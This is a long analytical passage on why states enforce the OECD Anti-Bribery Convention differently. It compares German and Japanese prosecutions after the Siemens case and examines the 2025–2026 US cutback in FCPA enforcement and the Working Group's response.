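In *Domestic Sources of State Compliance with International Law*, Gutterman (2008) asks why four similar exporting countries responded so differently to the Convention up to mid-2001. The United States and Germany passed satisfactory laws within about a year. France took until 2000, and its first bill would have exempted bribes owed under existing contracts. Britain passed no new law in that period.

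Gutterman first tests whether trade explains how the four governments behaved. They should have behaved alike if each simply sought commercial advantage for its country. If they instead followed their exporters' wishes, similar exporters should have wanted similar things. But American and German companies came to support the treaty, while British and French arms firms apparently opposed it.

Her own explanation starts with a domestic campaigner, in this case the national branch of Transparency International. The campaigner needs standing, access to decision-makers and an argument that fits a policy the government already cares about. The public must also be sensitive to corruption. Under these conditions, ministers may still prefer to tolerate bribery, but they can't defend that preference in public.

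In Germany, Transparency International held confidential meetings of company heads and senior officials, some chaired by a former federal president. It told the participants that foreign bribes led to kickbacks at home and were getting harder to hide. The French branch had little influence because many people in Paris thought it represented American interests. The British branch was well respected but presented bribery as a problem of overseas aid, which was not a priority for the government.

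France fits the theory of lists and scandals best. The government dropped its exemption for old contracts after other parties in the Working Group objected to it and a run of corruption scandals among French politicians made it embarrassing to keep.

This account has two problems. First, public sensitivity is hard to measure separately from its results. Gutterman classes Britain's scandals as minor partly because they provoked little political reaction there, which comes close to assuming the answer. Second, she measures laws rather than prosecutions. Siemens signed the open letter in favour of the treaty and went on paying bribes for years afterwards.

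Japan, which she does not study, ratified before any of the other nine largest exporters, so it would have looked like a model party on ratification dates alone. It had also lived through one of the worst corruption scandals of the century, when Lockheed bribed its prime minister. If general sensitivity to corruption were enough, Japanese prosecutors should have been among the most eager in the world to enforce the convention. Perhaps a scandal over a politician taking bribes does not make voters care whether their country's exporters pay bribes abroad.

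### The Siemens case

The German parliament made foreign bribery a crime in September 1998 and ended the tax deduction for bribes in March 1999. According to Gutterman, the tax change also created reporting duties new to German tax policy. Tax inspectors, who had once allowed companies to deduct bribes as a business expense, became a source of criminal cases. The OECD's *Phase 4 Report* (2018) on Germany calls the country one of the few parties to the Convention whose tax authorities regularly uncover foreign bribery.

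For several years, though, the new offence led to almost no results. The Working Group reviewed Germany in 1999 and 2003 and checked its progress in 2005. The earliest German case in the OECD's list of sanctions for foreign bribery itself comes from a German report for 2006–07. Japan's first case ended in March 2007. On this measure, the two countries had performed about equally badly for eight years.

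In November 2006 police and prosecutors from Munich searched Siemens offices and employees' homes. The company built power stations, trains and telephone networks, often for governments, and had kept secret funds to pay officials who awarded the contracts. The American SEC later alleged more than 4,200 corrupt payments between 2001 and 2007, totaling about $1.4 billion. The company's chairman and chief executive both left in 2007.

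A Munich court ordered Siemens to pay €201 million that October. In coordinated settlements with the other authorities on 15 December 2008, the company agreed to pay €395 million to the Munich prosecutors, a criminal fine of $450 million to the US Justice Department, and $350 million in profits to the SEC. Compliance Week puts the total at over $1.6 billion, of which slightly more than half went to Germany. In the United States, the parent company pleaded guilty to breaking the rules on accounts and internal controls but not to bribery, and BAE later avoided a bribery conviction in much the same way.

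American prosecutors could act because Siemens shares traded in New York. In the earlier model, this raised *q*, the chance of a foreign prosecution, for every German company with an American listing. But the Munich prosecutors moved first, which is a problem for the theory that the scandal created the will to enforce the law. The scandal began when they enforced it against one of Germany's most powerful employers. It may have changed what other prosecutors thought possible, but it can't explain why the Munich prosecutors were willing to act.

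### How much German enforcement grew

German states report their cases in anonymous form, and the 2018 examiners found that officials had supplied some key facts from memory. So the totals at each review are a better guide than a yearly series. The last row comes from the OECD's *Phase 4 Two-Year Follow-Up Report* (2021) on Germany.

| Sanctions since 1999, up to | Individuals | Companies | Cases |
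|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 review, early 2011 | 69 | 6 | 20 |
| December 2017 | 328 | 18 | 67 |
| December 2020 | 378 | 21 | 78 |

Many of the first 69 people counted came from the Siemens case. The number of cases then rose from fewer than two a year to nearly seven. Part of the increase reflects a change in counting, because in 2011 the OECD could count only convictions, while the later figures include settlements. A single case also accounts for 72 of the 259 people added by 2017. Even so, prosecutors investigated 121 cases in those seven years, which is hard to explain by a change in counting.

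After 2017 the pace fell from about 37 people a year to 17. This is consistent with the effect of a scandal wearing off, though the pandemic also disrupted the courts in 2020.

The location of Germany's cases gives some support to the idea that prosecutors learned how to pursue foreign bribery from the Siemens case. Up to 2017, German authorities had successfully applied the foreign bribery offence in 21 cases. Eight were in Bavaria, where Siemens has its headquarters, and six were in neighbouring Baden-Württemberg. But both states are major exporters, so they would have had a disproportionate number of cases anyway. In 2021 the Working Group was still asking Germany to share the experience of states like these with the others.

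Comparisons with Japan usually exaggerate Germany's lead. German prosecutors often charge people with other crimes, such as commercial bribery, tax offences or breach of trust (which can cover an employee's misuse of company money). The OECD's *Germany's strong foreign bribery enforcement should be matched with tougher sanctions* (2011) praised this as pragmatic. As a result, only 83 of the 328 people received sanctions for foreign bribery itself, and the OECD later moved nine of those to another category. Courts convicted 40 of the 83, and the other 43 settled.

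The OECD's *Phase 4 Report on Japan* (2019) counts 12 people convicted in Japan of foreign bribery by June 2019. Germany had 7.85 per cent of world exports in 2016 and Japan 4.2 per cent in 2017, so one would expect Germany to have about 1.9 times as many offenders as Japan.

| Individuals | Germany | Japan | Ratio | Ratio adjusted for exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sanctions in foreign bribery cases | 328 | 12 | 27 | 15 |
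| Sanctions for foreign bribery itself | 83 | 12 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Criminal convictions for foreign bribery | 40 | 12 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The last row understates Germany's lead because it leaves out people who paid to settle bribery cases, which is still a penalty. The first row overstates the lead because it counts offences for which there are no comparable Japanese figures. Roughly four to one seems a fair estimate, which is large but smaller than the lead in the headline totals.

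### The reform Germany did not pass

The Siemens case did much less to change how Germany treats companies. Under German law, companies cannot commit crimes, but they can be fined under the Administrative Offences Act. By 2017 German authorities had held companies liable in 17 of the 67 cases, and in the next three years they did so in 2 of 22. The OECD called this enforcement "critically low".

German prosecutors must in principle pursue individuals suspected of a crime, but they may choose whether to pursue a company. In 2018 the Working Group, citing Article 5, asked Germany either to remove this discretion or to protect it from interference by ministers. It also wanted larger fines and clear rules on what a company would gain by reporting itself.

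The Siemens settlement showed how weak Germany's fines were. Of the €395 million the company paid in December 2008, only €250,000 was a fine, and the rest was confiscated profit. In 2013, two years after the Working Group called for tougher sanctions, parliament raised the maximum fine from €1 million to €10 million, which was still trivial for a company of Siemens's size.

In September 2020 the German government sent parliament a bill that would have obliged prosecutors to pursue companies. Nine of the Working Group's 35 recommendations to Germany depended on the bill, which never became law. By March 2021 it still had no date for a first reading, and Germany had fully implemented 10 recommendations, partially implemented 7 and not implemented 18. Germany's unimplemented share was 51 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for Japan that year, even though Germany prosecutes more often. A country's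 record of implementing recommendations is therefore a poor guide to how often it prosecutes.

The Working Group kept asking Germany about corporate liability, and in March 2025, while parties were still negotiating a new coalition after an election, it told Germany to submit an expedited report that June on the coalition's plans, according to the OECD. The most recent change came instead through a 2026 reform of environmental criminal law. Mondaq's *Germany set to quadruple maximum corporate fines and codify statutory sentencing criteria* reports that the reform also raises the maximum fine for companies generally, to €40 million, four times the old limit. It also lets companies cite a genuine compliance programme or co-operation with the authorities to reduce a fine.

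Mondaq's *Germany raises corporate fine caps and formalises corporate assessment criteria* links these changes to recent EU directives, including one on environmental crime. EU law binds Germany and a court can enforce it, whereas the Working Group has no court. In 2011 reviewers asked Germany for whistleblower protection, but in 2021 the only such bill in preparation was one that an EU directive required.

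Germany's parliament did not change the basis of corporate liability even when the Siemens affair was fresh, so a defender of the scandal theory cannot easily blame the lack of reform in 2020 on the scandal's age. The success of the prosecution may have been part of the reason. Munich authorities had extracted €596 million from Siemens under the existing rules, so ministers could say that the law worked. In Britain, the collapse of the BAE inquiry let critics argue that the law had failed. A scandal may therefore do more for reform when it exposes a failure of the law than when prosecutors win.

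### Japan's few cases

Japan put its ban on foreign bribery into the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, a commercial statute administered by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI promotes exports and also tells companies how to interpret the ban.

The Working Group was dissatisfied from the start. It examined Japan's law in 1999 and 2002, published a Phase 2 review in 2005 and ordered a repeat evaluation, which took place in 2006. By then four inquiries had lapsed, mainly because Japan could not prosecute its own nationals for foreign bribery committed abroad. Japan's first foreign bribery case ended in 2007, which may mean the Working Group's pressure worked.

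| Case ended | Company and country of the officials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Kyudenko, Philippines | With the case below, six individuals and one company held liable |
| January 2009 | Pacific Consultants International, Vietnam | See above |
| October 2013 | Futaba Industrial, China | One executive fined |
| February 2015 | Japan Transportation Consultants, Vietnam, Indonesia and Uzbekistan | Company and three executives convicted |
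| March 2019 | Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems, Thailand | Two executives convicted, with a third still on trial that June |

The Futaba executive gave a Chinese official cash and a handbag, and was fined about $4,400, less than the bribe was worth. Japan Transportation Consultants paid $1.6 million in bribes to win railway work funded by Japan's own aid agency. In the Thai case, the company avoided prosecution by agreeing to give evidence against its former executives, the first such agreement in Japan.

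After Phase 3 in 2011, the Working Group used almost every measure short of a warning about Japanese companies. It wrote to ministers in 2012, 2014 and 2016, sent a technical mission to Tokyo in 2013 and a high-level mission in 2016, and issued public statements in 2014 and 2016. According to ECGnet, the Group asked in December 2013 for a plan to organise police and prosecutors so that they could look for cases themselves. The government assigned specialists in some offices, as Mizutani and Nagae record, but this produced few cases. Police found the Futaba bribe while investigating the company for something else, and the companies reported the two later cases.

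By 2019 the reviewers knew of 46 allegations against Japanese companies or citizens since 1999, and the Working Group had told Japan about half of them. Japan had investigated 30. Of the twelve investigations still open, six had begun just before the Phase 4 review and five after the examiners' visit to Tokyo.

This is unusually direct evidence that a review can make officials act, though they may do little. Some of the allegations had been on the Working Group's list for years, and in the nine cases that came from the list, officials had so far only asked other countries for legal assistance. In the terms of the earlier model, ministers had learned that *c*, the cost of exposure, was low enough to tolerate.

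The OECD's *Japan must urgently address long-standing concerns over foreign bribery enforcement* (2019) concluded that Japan's enforcement was too weak given the size of its economy and the risky places where its companies operate. But Japan is far from the worst, since sixteen parties to the convention had imposed no sanctions for foreign bribery by the end of 2024, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026).

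### Other reasons for the difference

The Phase 4 reviewers worried about political influence in Japan. The justice ministry received allegations before prosecutors did and tried to "clarify" at least ten of them, five of which never led to an investigation. It told the reviewers that it had never done this for any other crime. Its involvement may have contributed to delays of one to nine years, and several cases ended because the time limit had expired. A ministry can stop a case this way without ordering prosecutors to drop it.

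Germany's prosecutors are not fully independent of ministers either, as the Working Group's complaint about companies shows. The more important difference is probably that German law requires them to pursue individuals, while Japanese prosecutors have wide discretion over whom to charge. Germany's own record supports this explanation, since after the same scandal prosecutors brought many more cases against individuals, whom they had to pursue, but still brought few against companies, where they had a choice. This is the best alternative to the scandal theory, but the legal duty already existed in 1999, so it can't explain a rise that came a decade later.

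How easily prosecutors can settle cases must also matter. Acorn, who does not study Japan, argues that a country's methods affect how many cases it completes. As of 2018, Canada had relied entirely on trials and guilty pleas, while American and German prosecutors could also resolve cases without a finding of criminal guilt. More than two thirds of Germany's foreign bribery sanctions came from arrangements in which prosecutors or courts ended a case on conditions, usually a payment. Japan had nothing similar until June 2018. The reviewers also thought its prosecutors relied too heavily on confessions and voluntary co-operation and too little on searches.

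The broader legal tradition explains less. Germany and Japan both have civil law systems, and Japan borrowed heavily from German law. Korea did too, partly through Japan, yet Asian Century Institute's *Japan's bribery problems* counts nine successful Korean prosecutions between 2002 and Phase 3, while Japan, with a much larger economy, had two.

American enforcement alone can't explain the difference, because American prosecutors pursued Japanese companies too. The engineering company JGC agreed to pay $218.8 million in 2011 over bribes in Nigeria, and the trading house Marubeni pleaded guilty in 2014 over bribes in Indonesia and paid $88 million. As the OECD noted in 2019, several of Japan's big industrial groups had appeared in allegations, but no Japanese court had convicted any of them of foreign bribery. The penalties against JGC and Marubeni were much smaller than the one Siemens paid,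 so a very large American case might have pushed the Japanese government to act.

The two countries also export similar goods, including cars, machinery, electronics and chemicals. Germany is a leading arms exporter too, and defence companies appear often in its cases, which probably adds something to its total. But most German exports go to other EU countries, while Japanese companies do much of their business in Asian countries where officials often ask for bribes. On balance, differences in exports do not explain why Japan has fewer cases.

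### Reform in Tokyo without a scandal

Japan's parliament has responded to the Working Group more readily than its prosecutors have. In 2011 the Group asked Japan to allow confiscation of the proceeds of foreign bribery and to criminalize laundering them, according to UNSW's *Serious Concerns Remain over Japan's Enforcement of Foreign Bribery Law*. Parliament did both in June 2017, a year after the high-level mission.

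The 2019 review led to a longer dispute. The Working Group's priority recommendations were higher fines for people and companies, a longer time limit for prosecution, and jurisdiction over Japanese companies whose foreign employees pay bribes abroad. In January 2020, METI convened a study group, which could not agree on any reform and dismissed the recommendations as unfounded and irrelevant to Japan. The government then stopped working on them. The chair of the Working Group wrote to four Japanese ministers and, according to the OECD's *Phase 4 Two-Year Follow-Up Report* (2021) on Japan, received no official reply.

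In October 2021 the Working Group decided to send a technical mission, issue a public statement, summon Japan's ambassador and demand another report within five months. The mission took place in November 2022. In March 2023 a METI advisory body proposed the changes that the study group had rejected. Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025* describes this as a response to the OECD's recommendations. Parliament had passed the changes by June 2023, when the Working Group considered Japan's fifth expedited report.

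The amendments came into force on 1 April 2024. The maximum prison sentence rose from five years to ten, and the maximum fine rose from ¥5 million to ¥30 million for individuals and from ¥300 million to ¥1 billion for companies. The longer sentence also extended the time limit for prosecution from five years to seven. Japan can now prosecute a Japanese company for a bribe that a non-Japanese employee pays abroad.

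No scandal comparable to Siemens preceded this reform, so the scandal theory is wrong as a general claim about legislation. The Working Group succeeded by pressing the same few points for nearly four years in reports, letters and visits. The changes were also politically easy, because they amended a technical statute in a package that dealt mostly with intellectual property, and no minister had to confront a large company. Germany also raised its fines through a bill on another subject.

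The theory fits prosecutions better, since they rose steeply in Germany after the Siemens scandal and hardly at all in Japan, although two countries are too few to settle the matter. Japan's new law provides a further test because it gives prosecutors more time and a wider reach. If they still bring only one case every few years, the old law's defects can no longer be the reason.

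## The United States cuts back its enforcement, 2025–2026

Siemens, BAE and Marubeni all paid large penalties to the United States, whose prosecutors did much of the enforcement that other parties to the Convention neglected. On 10 February 2025 President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to stop opening foreign bribery cases and to review its existing ones. The Working Group, which had spent years pressing reluctant governments to enforce the Convention, now had to press the United States, which had demanded the treaty.

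### The order and the argument for it

Trump complained in *Executive Order 14209* (2025) that officials had stretched the FCPA "beyond proper bounds" and that enforcing it impeded American foreign policy, which is the president's responsibility. He asked the attorney general, Pam Bondi, for new guidelines within 180 days. Five days before the order, Bondi had told the Justice Department's FCPA unit to concentrate on bribery that helps drug cartels and other international criminal groups. Neither step changed the statute, which only Congress can repeal.

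In a fact sheet published the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025), the White House argues that American companies lose business because the law forbids them to do what their foreign competitors commonly do. It also argues that national security depends on American companies winning assets such as ports and mineral rights abroad.

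Trump had said much the same in 2012, when he called the FCPA a "horrible law" that made the United States the world's policeman. But enforcement surged in his first term, according to the *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies in these cases. His opinion of the law alone therefore could not have predicted what he did in 2025.

Critics of the order tend to understate the case for it. By the end of 2024, sixteen parties had never sanctioned anyone for foreign bribery, and in the earlier model a state whose rivals shirk does better by shirking too. Every administration also sets priorities for its prosecutors, who can't pursue every case.

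The weakest part is the claim that prosecutors were too hard on American companies. Nicola Bonucci and two former chairs of the Working Group, Mark Pieth and Drago Kos, joined others in a letter to Bondi, which pointed out that most defendants over the previous decade had been foreign companies and individuals. The letter, reported in *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* (Johnson, 2025), also warned that American companies would face more demands for bribes and more investigations by other countries. *FCPA Enforcement* (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 2019 report for the French government had made the opposite complaint, that Washington was using the FCPA as a weapon against European companies.

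Both complaints could be true. The law could cost foreign companies more in fines and American companies more in lost contracts, which would not appear in any list of penalties. But losing contracts is a reason to get other countries to enforce their own laws, as American diplomats had tried to do for two decades before 1997.

### The guidelines of June 2025

Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ended the pause on 9 June 2025, two months ahead of the target, by issuing the new guidelines. Prosecutors are to ask whether a case involves a cartel or similar organisation, whether identifiable Americans lost business because of the bribery, whether it touches defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure, and whether there is strong evidence that particular individuals acted corruptly. No single answer is decisive, and prosecutors may consider other factors. They are also to ask whether a foreign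 authority is willing and able to take the case, and to consider how an investigation would affect a company's business and employees.

Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's Criminal Division, said that the common thread was "the vindication of U.S. interests" and that prosecutors should leave other cases to their foreign counterparts. This is hard to reconcile with Article 5's ban on considering national economic interest. Bonucci told Johnson that the new approach may violate the article. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) adds that the department had previously not generally considered American security or economic interests when deciding whether to open a case.

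If an American company bribes a minister and takes a contract from a French rival, the case is a low priority on the second question because no American competitor has lost anything. If the French company pays the bribe and the American one loses the contract, the case becomes a high priority. The guidelines state that prosecutors will not choose targets by nationality, but this question would often have the same effect as doing so. It is inconsistent with Article 5 even on Davis's lenient reading, which requires prosecutors to weigh harm at home and abroad equally.

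The concern for employees is less new, since American prosecutors already had to consider the harm a conviction would do to innocent people. The fourth factor also allows almost any serious case, because prosecutors who charge an individual should have strong evidence of corrupt intent anyway. Liberty Mutual, an American insurer, was one of the first companies to settle afterwards. Its Indian branch had paid about $1.47 million to officials at state-owned banks. Gibson Dunn could not tell from the published facts which of the four factors applied, if any did.

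In 2006 British ministers insisted that commercial interests had played no part in closing the BAE inquiry, whereas the American government gave its economic reasons in a public document. This was more honest and made its motive easy to prove, but it also left the Working Group with no hidden motive to expose.

### Fewer cases and fewer prosecutors

Gibson Dunn's totals cover actions by both the Justice Department and the SEC.

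| Period | President | Actions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–16 | Obama, second term | 126 | 31.5 |
| 2017–20 | Trump, first term | 164 | 41 |
| 2021–24 | Biden | 96 | 24 |
| 2025 | Trump, second term | 8 | 8 |

The pause accounts for part of the fall. All eight actions came after the guidelines, so the annual rate for the rest of the year was about 14. This is still well below the Biden average, and the eight include two defendants charged only with related crimes. The two companies that settled in 2025 paid a total of about $123 million, compared with more than $1.28 billion in FCPA penalties the year before.

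None of the eight came from the SEC. Trump's order did not apply to the agency, but one of its senior enforcement officials said in March that it would follow the Justice Department's lead. The SEC brought no FCPA actions in 2025 and effectively disbanded its specialist unit.

Counts of completed cases are a poor guide to future enforcement, because most of these cases began years ago. The number of investigations dropped is a better guide. The review ended about half of the department's active FCPA investigations, according to Just Security's *A Year Later*, whose author coordinated American anti-corruption policy from 2022 to 2024 and is a critic of the pause. Gibson Dunn, a defence firm, reports that prosecutors phoned a company's lawyers to tell them whether its investigation would continue or stop. In the firm's experience, prosecutors gave no detailed reasons.

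Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025) lists companies that announced the end of an investigation, including Stryker, Toyota and Bombardier. Most of the companies did not mention the order, so some inquiries might have ended anyway. Canadian police were still investigating Bombardier's sale of aircraft to Indonesia's national airline after the Americans had stopped. The department also released four companies early from settlements that required them to report on their compliance. Three had six or seven months left, and the fourth was about halfway through its three-year term.

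The number of prosecutors in the FCPA unit reportedly fell from 32 in January 2025 to 15 in July. The department's budget request proposed removing its attachés from eight countries or cities, including France, England and Germany, which would make joint investigations harder. In June 2026, three more FCPA prosecutors announced they were leaving, though the department advertised for replacements the same month.

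### The cases that went on

In the largest settlement of 2025, the telephone company TIGO Guatemala agreed in November to pay $118.2 million for bribing legislators between 2012 and 2018. Prosecutors said that a banker had supplied some of the cash from drug trafficking, which linked the case to organised crime, a priority under the new guidelines. They had closed the case in 2018 and reopened it two years later, long before the guidelines existed.

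Some defendants cited the president's order in their defense. Carl Zaglin, who ran a uniform company in Georgia, argued that his prosecution for bribing Honduran officials was the kind of abuse Trump had described. Prosecutors replied that the order gave defendants no rights, and that Zaglin had been competing with other American companies. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Autumn Review 2025* (2025) suggests that the case may have continued after the review because his competitors were American. A jury convicted him in September 2025.

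The first people charged after the pause were two businessmen accused of bribing officials at Mexico's state oil company. A jury convicted one of them, Ramón Rovirosa, in December 2025. The judge acquitted him in April 2026 because prosecutors had not called the translators of his Spanish messages as witnesses, and the Justice Department appealed.

In March 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute Balt, a medical device company, over alleged bribes to a doctor at a French public hospital. Balt had reported itself, and it gave up $1.2 million in profits and settled with the French authorities at the same time, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights Summer 2026*. That summer Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural company, settled over FCPA violations.

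October 2026 was the busiest month, but its cases were mostly old. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance company BizJet, pleaded guilty on 30 October. His employer had settled in 2012, but police in Panama did not catch him until May 2026. Charles Finkel admitted conspiring to bribe a Brazilian tax official in connection with contracts that began in 2008. A judge also upheld the August conviction of Asante Berko, a former banker, for a scheme to bribe officials in Ghana. The department evidently still finishes the FCPA cases it inherited, but it will be several years before it is clear whether it is starting enough new ones.

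The case of Gautam Adani, an Indian billionaire, is the hardest to interpret. In November 2024 prosecutors charged him and others over an alleged scheme to pay about $265 million in bribes for solar energy contracts in India. In May 2026 they asked a judge to dismiss the charges. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) cites media reports that Adani's lawyers had mentioned investing $10 billion in the United States and creating up to 15,000 jobs. The Justice Department said that this had not influenced its decision and that India was better placed to handle the matter. Adani swore that he knew of no promises in exchange for the dismissal. He settled a separate SEC case for $6 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

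There is a respectable argument that India should handle an Indian businessman's alleged bribes to Indian officials. But anyone testing the decision against Article 5 would face the same problem as the BAE examiners, because a legitimate reason and a forbidden one would have led to the same result. The judge could at least demand an explanation, and he did.

### What the Working Group did

The Working Group discussed the order at its next plenary, on 11–14 March 2025. According to the OECD's summary, the United States gave an oral update, other parties expressed concern about the order's possible effect on the Convention, and the group invited the United States to report back in June. But Johnson and Just Security both report that the Justice Department did not attend.

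These accounts are compatible. The summary attributes the update to the United States without naming a department, so officials from another department, perhaps diplomats, could have given it. According to the summary, the group also postponed the regular American update on enforcement until June, which makes sense if nobody from the department that prosecutes the cases attended.

The plenary met on 24–27 June. Its agenda included an "ad hoc oral report" by the United States, and the press reported that Galeotti led the Justice Department's delegation. The OECD has published summaries of that meeting and of the plenaries in December 2025 and March 2026, but the discussions are confidential.

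Pieth thought the response was too weak. He told Johnson that the OECD should have publicly criticised both the pause and the new emphasis on American interests, as the Working Group did over BAE when he chaired it. In the BAE case, the group ordered a repeat evaluation within three months. In March 2025 it asked Denmark's ambassador to appear because Danish reports were late, but it asked the United States, which had suspended enforcement of its foreign bribery law, for another update.

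The group had an excuse in March, when the order was a month old and the guidelines had not been issued. By the end of June it had the guidelines, including the question about harm to Americans. Johnson notes that the United States is the OECD's largest financial contributor, but there is no evidence that money explains the group's caution. The group may have judged that a public quarrel would drive the Americans away. If so, its caution had poor results. Bonucci and Daniel wrote in August 2026 that the United States had visibly reduced both its caseload and its engagement with the group.

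The Working Group may have helped shorten the pause. The guidelines appeared fifteen days before the plenary in Paris at which the United States was due to report, and Galeotti would have been in an awkward position there without them. Ethixbase360's *Top Five Takeaways from the 2025 FCPA Year in Review Webinar*, a summary of a talk by a former head of the FCPA unit, notes that the end of the pause coincided with the June meeting. Britain also seems to have timed an announcement to suit the Working Group in 2007.

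But the only evidence for this theory is that the dates coincide. No official has said that the meeting affected the schedule, and the department had its own reasons to finish early. It had pending trials to deal with and had already revised its policy on corporate crime in May. The content of the guidelines also counts against the theory, since a government trying to satisfy the other parties would hardly have told prosecutors to look for harm to American companies. At most, the review affected when the guidelines came out.

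Trump signed the order in front of reporters, so the probability of exposure, *p* in the earlier model, was as high as it could be. The cost of exposure, *c*, must have been close to zero for an administration that regarded the policy as an achievement. The Working Group had leverage over Brazil, which wanted to join the OECD, and over Japan, whose ministers disliked being singled out, but it had no comparable leverage over the United States.

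### Whether others follow or take over

Bonucci and Daniel want the Working Group to answer the American argument on its own terms. They accept that foreign bribery is a matter of competition, but point out that the case for leniency toward one's own exporters predates the Convention and prevailed everywhere outside the United States before 1997. A party that acts on that case brings back the original prisoner's dilemma, because every other party then has the same reason to stop enforcing.

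This argument is logically sound, but it depends on other governments responding in kind, and it is too early to say whether they will. The American cutback does lower the risk of a foreign prosecution, *q*, for companies in every other country. The risk falls least for companies whose bribes take business from American competitors, so a European company bidding against other Europeans probably has the most to gain.

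Meanwhile, the American government has continued to complain about weak enforcement elsewhere. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative found that Brazil did too little to combat bribery and corruption, and used this as one of several grounds for a 25 per cent tariff, which the American government confirmed in July. The Working Group had also criticised Brazil, but it has no penalty nearly as severe. Other parties are unlikely to see the tariff as a defence of the Convention, because the United States had just cut back its own enforcement.

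The pause also disrupted other countries' work. Stéphane de Navacelle, a lawyer in Paris, told Johnson that between March and August 2025 he was instructed to stop assisting the American side of an active investigation shared with French prosecutors. An Italian lawyer noticed far fewer extradition requests from the United States.

In March 2025 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), France's financial prosecutor (the Parquet National Financier) and the Swiss attorney general's office announced a joint taskforce. Many observers took it as a response to the pause, though the SFO's director, Nick Ephgrave, denied this. The taskforce has no jurisdiction of its own, and its members must still request evidence from each other through the usual legal channels. By August 2026 Bonucci and Daniel regarded it as a framework for co-operation, not a source of joint cases.

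Its members have settled cases separately. In September 2025 the French company SURYS, which makes holograms for passports, agreed to pay €18.4 million over alleged corruption in Ukraine, and a further €3.8 million to compensate the Ukrainian state. On 1 May 2026 the defence company Ultra Electronics settled with the SFO over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria, agreeing to pay a £10 million fine and £4.8 million in costs. It was the SFO's first such agreement since 2021, and it used the offence of failing to prevent bribery that Parliament created in 2010.

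Swiss prosecutors have also continued to pursue companies. But a Working Group delegation visited Bern in 2025 to press for higher fines and protection for whistleblowers in private companies (OECD, *Switzerland should promptly adopt legislative reforms to protect private sector whistleblowers*, 2025). Switzerland, one of the three countries expected to make up for reduced US enforcement, therefore still lacked laws that the group considered essential.

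These sums are small by American standards. The OECD's *Sanctioning foreign bribery through multijurisdictional resolutions* gives the best measure of the gap. It studies cases in which two or more countries co-ordinated their penalties for the same scheme, a practice that began with Siemens in 2008. The OECD's summary of the results, *How countries are joining forces to tackle cross-border corruption* (2026), reports 31 such cases by March 2026, in which 12 countries reached 114 resolutions with at least 74 companies. The penalties and confiscations came to more than $33.7 billion, an average of over $1 billion a case. All but one of the resolutions avoided a full trial.

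The OECD presents this as evidence that enforcement is spreading. Since 2019, nearly 86 per cent of the cases have included at least one country whose officials took the bribes, and such countries have received an estimated $12.6 billion of the money in all. Previously, rich countries kept the fines. But the United States took part in all 31 cases and accounted for about 58 per cent of the resolutions, according to an account of the same study by anticor.world (2026). Brazil accounted for 15 per cent, the United Kingdom 7, Switzerland 6 and France 4. The record therefore can't show how well the system works without the United States.

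In one encouraging example, the Singaporean shipbuilder Seatrium announced settlements with Brazil and Singapore in July 2025, worth about $190 million, over bribery connected with the oil company Petrobras. Singapore agreed to deduct up to $53 million of the Brazilian penalty from its own, so that the company would not pay twice. The study does not seem to count this as a separate case. When one of Seatrium's predecessors settled with the same two countries in 2017, the Justice Department was also involved.

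Two governments can divide a penalty between themselves fairly easily. Bonucci and Daniel note that in larger cases a single authority has usually led the settlement, and that no one yet knows who would decide each country's share or whether one country's settlement should prevent another from prosecuting the same company. They hope the Working Group will make these questions central to Phase 5.

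## Whether review makes governments enforce

The United States took part in all 31 joint settlements that the OECD has studied, which leaves open how much the other parties have done. In January 2026 the OECD published national enforcement figures for 1999 to 2024, a period that ends just before the American pause. In criminal proceedings, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery, and they had imposed a further 201 civil and administrative sanctions. Sixteen of the 46 parties had not reported punishing anyone. New criminal sanctions on individuals fell from about 30 a year through 2021 to about 22 a year afterward.

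### What the totals can and can't show

The fall is less alarming than it looks. At the old rate, the parties would have sanctioned 24 more people in the three years to 2024, and a single investigation can produce that many. Acorn and Allen (2021) found in *Transnational Legal Spillover?* that all of Hungary's enforcement actions, more than two dozen, came from one inquiry into the company Magyar Telekom. Prosecutors have also used related charges, such as false accounting and money laundering, more often. Criminal sanctions on individuals for these offences rose from about three a year to nearly seven, which offsets roughly two fifths of the fall.

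The OECD's release gives no figures for individual countries, but a little under half is a reasonable guess for the American share of sanctions. Adding Gibson Dunn's totals for 2017–24 to the 428 FCPA cases of the previous twenty years gives 688 American actions. If each had led to one sanction for foreign bribery, the United States would account for 54 per cent of the parties' 1,268. But the American count includes accounting cases, which the OECD lists separately, and some failed prosecutions. Adding the OECD's 224 criminal sanctions for related offences to the total lowers the American share to 46 per cent.

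Totals of people punished are a poor way to compare countries. By that measure Hungary looks like one of the most active enforcers in Europe, but it completed cases in only one of the eight years from 2009 to 2016. Finland has completed only a handful of cases, some of which ended in acquittal, but it completed at least one in six of those years. Acorn and Allen therefore count the years in which a country completed a case. They include acquittals because a prosecutor who loses in court has still tried to enforce the law. In Italy, time limits ended many early cases, so a count of convictions would understate how active some prosecutors were.

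The number of parties that have punished somebody is flawed in a different way, because it can only go up. Eleven of the original signatories had completed a case by the end of 2008. The figure was 23 of 44 parties by about 2020, and 30 of 46 had imposed a sanction by the end of 2024. This is real progress, but a country that convicted one executive in 2007 and then stopped enforcing would still count as an enforcer today.

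### Transparency International's ratings

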